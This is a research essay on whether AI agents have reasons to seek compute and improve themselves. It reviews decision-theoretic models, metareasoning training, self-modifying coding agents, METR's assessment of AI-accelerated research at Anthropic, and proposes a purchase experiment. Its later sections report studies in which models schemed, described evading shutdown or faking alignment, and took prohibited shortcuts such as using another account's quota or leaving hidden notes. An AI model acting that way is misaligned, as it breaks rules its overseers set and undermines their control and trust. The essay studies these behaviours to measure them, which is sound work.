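Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers. Turner and colleagues mention this suggestion, as do Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but neither paper's model explains why the machine would want the computers. The agents in these models, and in Tarsney's and Gallow's, need no time to find the best option, so they gain nothing from thinking faster. The same is true of the perfect agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

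Suppose a safe has 1,000 possible codes, and an agent has one attempt to open it. The agent has all the data it needs to work out the code, but the calculation takes ten seconds on its machine and the safe will lock permanently after five. It therefore has to guess, with a 0.001 chance of success. A machine twice as fast would raise this to 1. A perfect planner with the same data, goals and buttons would open the safe anyway, so the faster machine would not help it.

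A perfect planner could still want processors for uses other than planning, such as running simulated lives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model could also treat compute as a resource that lets an agent act every turn instead of every hundred turns, though they call this somewhat ad hoc. The extra compute would let the agent act more often but would not improve its choices. They suggest that incentives to acquire computing power, or to become more rational, may apply only to agents with limited rationality, and their model does not include such agents.

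They argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation probably would too, provided it could work out how. This is plausible for energy, but it doesn't carry over to compute used to make decisions, because an agent that is closer to perfect has less to gain from thinking faster. Tarsney's account of self-improvement has the same problem, since a perfect reasoner has already extracted everything it can from its evidence.

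Skyrms offers a partial solution by extending Good's theorem to what Good called dynamic probability, where beliefs change through thought alone. The agent has to trust its own thinking, in the sense that if it learned that thinking would leave it 70 percent sure of something, it should be 70 percent sure already. The agent facing the safe can satisfy this condition. It gives each code a probability of 1/1,000 and expects the calculation to raise one code's probability to 1, with each code equally likely to be that one. Good's theorem then applies to its free thinking just as it does to free evidence.

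But thinking usually takes time, and an agent that can't instantly work out a code may not be able to work out the value of a faster processor either. A result about real agents needs a model in which goals vary and thinking takes time.

The earlier worked example with exponential returns gives a simple version. The agent still loses 10 for each second of delay and can buy one doubling of speed for 200, but now nobody knows its goals, so the value of success, S, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. For S above 10, the doubling is worth about 5 ln S − 10 per decision. For simplicity, the agent weights its decisions equally and values speed correctly.

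| Decisions ahead | Share of agents that should buy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

If the doubling cost 2,000 instead of 200, the agents would need ten times as many decisions ahead of them for the shares to stay the same.

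## How present AI systems use, seek and improve computation

The random agents in the last example calculate what extra speed is worth to them and acquire it whenever that exceeds what they must give up for it. Nobody has shown that present AI systems make this calculation. They spend a lot of computation on hard questions, and some of them improve other AI systems, or their own software, when people tell them to. Neither behavior shows that AI systems already seek compute or better minds for purposes of their own, because an agent can think for the right length of time without seeking a faster processor, and can improve itself only because it was told to.

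### Matching thought to the question

A language model that reasons writes out its working before it answers. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes computation to produce, so the length of the working roughly measures how much the model has thought. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward based on the value of computation:

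R = ln π(y | z, x) − ln π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer and z the working. The model gives the correct answer a probability of π(y | x) without the working and π(y | z, x) with it. The working is l(z) tokens long, and γ is the penalty per token.

If γ is 0.005, 200 tokens of working reduce the reward by 1. If the working raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to ln 4, or 1.39, and the reward is 0.39. On a second question, where the working raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the first two terms come to only 0.10 and the reward is −0.90. Training on this reward should therefore teach the model to answer the second question without much working.

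De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models using a score that accounted for both correctness and length. For each question, the model wrote four versions of its working, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above average. They did this five times. Compared with the same models trained only to get correct answers, these models used 23 and 32 percent fewer tokens and were slightly more accurate. On questions the smaller model could have answered without any working, it wrote about half as much as on the others.

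Unlike the value of computation, the reward measures improvement on a logarithmic scale, so raising the chance of a correct answer from 1 to 10 percent counts as much as raising it from 10 to 100 percent. Someone who only wants correct answers would value the second improvement ten times as highly. The penalty per token is fixed from outside, as in the metalevel decision problem.

In commercial products, the user often decides how much the model thinks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes how providers sell thinking as a setting, with more effort producing more tokens. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. That is a gain of roughly seven percentage points each time the number of tokens, and so the user's bill, doubles.

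At a given setting, models still think more about harder problems. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several mental skills, reports that token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. This growth doesn't show that models think for the right length of time.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that the best reasoning budget for a set of mathematics problems ranges from about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. *When2Think* (2026) reports that a reasoning model used an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest level of the same problems, and treats this as excessive. The two papers may have used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the waste on easy problems is sometimes modest.

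Very long reasoning can reduce accuracy. With no length imposed, R1-32B answered 54.2 percent of questions correctly when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 47.3 percent when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell almost as much, from 53.8 to 48.2 percent, when researchers forced the model to write at those lengths, so the drop is probably not just because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. A higher token limit could have negative value for a model that keeps reasoning after it should have stopped.

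*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. Any reasoning after that point is redundant or harmful. The average length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of how much thought a problem needs, because a verbose model makes every problem look hard.

Training can bring models closer to using the right amount of computation. The *When2Think* model used 2,276 fewer tokens than the original model on the hardest level, with no loss of accuracy. On school mathematics problems altered to be misleading, it used more tokens and its accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points.

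Another approach puts the decision in a separate program. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that checks how much a model's answers agree so far, then stops, asks the same model again or consults a different one. Consulting another model resembles paying an adviser, so this controller has a wider choice than the agent in the earliest example, though it still can't choose to increase its capacity.

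### Dividing a budget between questions

To decide whether a faster machine is worth its price, an agent has to add up the machine's benefits across many future problems. Dividing a fixed amount of computation between several problems is a simpler test of a similar skill. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions, their point values and a limit on total tokens for the exam, and could work on the questions in any order.

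The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between that order and the order they followed was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. The number of tokens they spent on a question barely depended on its points, which ranged from 1 to 15. The correlation was 0.00 on exams with five questions, 0.04 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. As exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the five open-weight models seriously attempted fell from 80 to 40 percent.

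The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that models react to difficulty once they start a question, rather than deciding in advance which questions deserve more work. In one set of exams, 32 percent of the models' tokens went to questions they had got wrong even when allowed up to 40,960 tokens for a single question.

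Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but not more effectively. With 20 questions, the open-weight models seriously attempted 54 percent of them instead of 40 percent, but the correlation between points and effort fell from 0.16 to 0.08. At this length, every model would have scored higher by answering each question separately with a twentieth of the budget.

The study shows that a model can be good at thinking about one problem but bad at deciding which problems are worth thinking about. A model that barely responds to the points printed beside a question may also respond incorrectly to the number of questions still to come, so it could easily misjudge the value of a faster machine. The study didn't include the strongest closed models, which may do better.

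### Improving AI systems on instruction

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a program that rewrites its own code. It makes a change and then tests the result, which relaxes the main requirement of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that a change first be proved useful.

The program starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature for its software and receives the proposal as a task. It then writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins an archive. The program picks agents from anywhere in the archive to repeat the process, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents so far.

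After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20.0 percent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work. Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions that did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest agent.

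The comparison with the unchanged original agent is good evidence that the improvements helped the agents make further improvements. But the language model never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Among the delivery agent's options, the improvements correspond to better tools and heuristics rather than a new mind, so the risk of a change in goals was small. The agents also never had to decide whether improvement was worth the resources it used, because the researchers had already decided that.

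Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in the same month, May 2025. Its Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a job-scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve therefore increased the compute available to Google and helped to train the models it runs on, but Google's engineers chose the problems and wrote the tests.

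Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are. The search can therefore favour a change that brings no immediate gain but makes better changes possible later. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

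### A company that supplies the motive

AI systems now also help to build their own successors. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how much this speeds up work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, looked at internal data on models, staff and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees.

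METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. This implies that without that help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

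Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models from July may already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

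| Case | Who set the goal | Who supplied the compute | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers | The researchers | Coding benchmarks they chose |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's engineers | Google | Automatic tests the engineers wrote |
| AI research at Anthropic | The company | The company | The company |

Anthropic fits the argument's premises much better than its models need to. It expects to make decisions for many years, it can always use a better model, and it can raise money for processors. So here the company, rather than the model, takes the step from valuing computation to acquiring compute. A model whose only goal was to finish its assigned work could have contributed just as much to the acceleration.

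METR's results are only weak evidence against Salib's prediction that AIs will decline to build more capable successors until they can align them. Any reluctance Anthropic's models have hasn't stopped that work from speeding up, but the models may have no long-term goals for a successor to threaten, may not see the danger, or may do as they are told.

### Tests for instrumental goals

Showing that a model seeks something as a means to another goal takes a different kind of test. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced such a test, InstrumentalEval, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) describe it and apply it to a newer model in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. The test's 76 written scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned. None of these categories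 is about acquiring compute, though a copy would need compute to run.

The model only describes what it would do, and another model judges whether the answer shows instrumental reasoning. Some scenarios strongly suggest a particular answer. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for any steps that "humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model's boss cares only about results and may replace it. A model that gives a scheming answer may be continuing the story in the prompt.

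Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. Instrumental reasoning appeared in 25.0 percent of answers after training on example answers, and in 38.2 percent after training on people's or models' preferences between answers. The share reached 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger model of the same family, it fell from 35.5 percent after the first stage to 22.4 percent after the last.

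If reinforcement learning in general taught models to pursue instrumental goals, the share should have kept rising. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that it did not because solving a mathematics problem correctly gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This fits the argument's premises, since each problem ends when the model answers it and nothing carries over to the next.

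However, the whole pattern may depend on the judge. A second model scored the same answers and agreed with the first judge on 75.0 percent of them at the first stage and 88.2 percent at the last. These are exactly the figures that would result if the second judge had found no instrumental reasoning at all, and the average gap between the two judges' scores at these stages matches what would result if it had given every answer a zero. Alparslan and colleagues call the agreement moderate and warn against relying on the absolute rates, but the change over time may be equally unreliable.

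Explicit instructions can also produce high rates of scheming. In *SchemeArena* (2026), four models schemed in 74 to 81 percent of tests when the prompt gave them a long-term goal.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer and observed what they did, rather than asking them. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. The rules usually prohibited the shortcut, and no prompt suggested it. In one task, the agent has to submit a job to a shared cluster of processors before a deadline. It can ask for a larger quota or use an account that isn't its own.

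The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four tasks, including the one about the cluster, produced 13 cases in 960 runs, or 1.4 percent.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each task in eight versions, which lets them separate some possible causes. Each version below had 210 runs.

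| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Prohibited, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Prohibited, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence in these studies that models choose such actions as a means to an end. Both versions allow the shortcut, so obedience can't explain the difference. Role-play is also a less likely explanation than in InstrumentalEval, because the agents had ordinary work to do and no character to play. Models clearly mentioned being in a test in only 11 transcripts, ten of which contained no shortcut, though models can suspect a test without mentioning it.

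The finding that higher stakes made no difference is limited evidence, because models completed their tasks in 98.9 percent of valid runs when the official procedure worked. The shortcut could add almost nothing, however important the task was. Stakes should matter when the procedure is blocked, but no version combined a blocked procedure with a critical task.

The results also provide little evidence about whether models want compute. The processors in the cluster task would run somebody else's job and wouldn't help the agent think. Another task, where the shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions, comes closer to cognitive enhancement. But in most versions of both tasks, taking the shortcut breaks a rule, so a model that wanted more capacity but respected the rules would behave the same as a model that didn't want it.

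Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues that tested for resource acquisition, self-preservation and goal protection in realistic settings. It found low rates of these behaviors, but the rates changed greatly when wording in the prompt encouraged the agent to act independently.

### An experiment to isolate the step

A better test would permit an agent to buy more capacity for its own thinking, and check whether it does so when the expected gain exceeds what it spends. Suppose a model has to solve a series of problems and maximise its total points. The documentation lists several things it may buy with points, one of which permanently doubles the number of tokens it can use on each problem. The prompt doesn't draw attention to this option. The researchers have already found that the doubling raises the model's accuracy on similar problems from 60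 to 75 percent.

The upgrade then gains 0.15 times the points per problem, times the number of problems left. Giving each factor two values produces eight conditions:

| Problems left | Points for each | Price | Gain before price | Should it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 | No |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 240 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 15 | No |
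| 40 | 10 | 120 | 60 | No |
| 10 | 40 | 120 | 60 | No |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 | Yes |

The experiment needs all eight cases because a model that based its choice only on the number of problems, buying whenever there were 40, would be right in six. So would a model that used only the points or only the price. A model that had learned only that more compute is good would buy every time and be right in four.

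If the purchases didn't follow this pattern, the model might lack the motive, or it might be bad at the calculation. Fan and colleagues' exams make bad calculation a plausible explanation. The researchers could separate the two by asking the model, in other runs, whether the upgrade would pay for itself. If it answered correctly but didn't buy the upgrade unprompted, it would lack the motive or the habit of looking for such opportunities.

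They should also include a useless upgrade, like the useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*. For example, the problems could be so easy that the model always solved them with its original budget. If it still bought the upgrade, its purpose would not be to solve more problems. A version with processors that earned points directly, without helping the model think, would show whether the model distinguished decision use from production use.

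The number of runs needed depends on how often models buy. To distinguish purchase rates of 20 and 50 percent reliably, the researchers would need about 40 runs in each condition. For rates of 2 and 5 percent, which are closer to those in *Instrumental Choices*, they would need about 600 in each condition.

The same design could test for self-improvement. Instead of buying tokens, the model could spend some of its points to write a tool that helps with every later problem. Live-SWE-Agent writes such tools when told to solve software problems. The model could also hand over the remaining problems to a more accurate successor. If it was less willing to hand them over when told in the documentation that the successor had a different goal, it would show the concern for goal preservation that Omohundro and Salib expect.

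The horizon is harder to control than the points or the price. A language model usually keeps no memory from one session to the next, so problems in later sessions may not be part of its future. The researchers could tell a model in some runs that it will solve all 40 problems itself, and in others that separate copies will solve the last 30 and inherit the upgrade. A model that bought the upgrade only in the first case would be acting to raise its own score. One that bought it in both cases would have a horizon that extends beyond its own session, and so a reason to invest in capacity it would never use.
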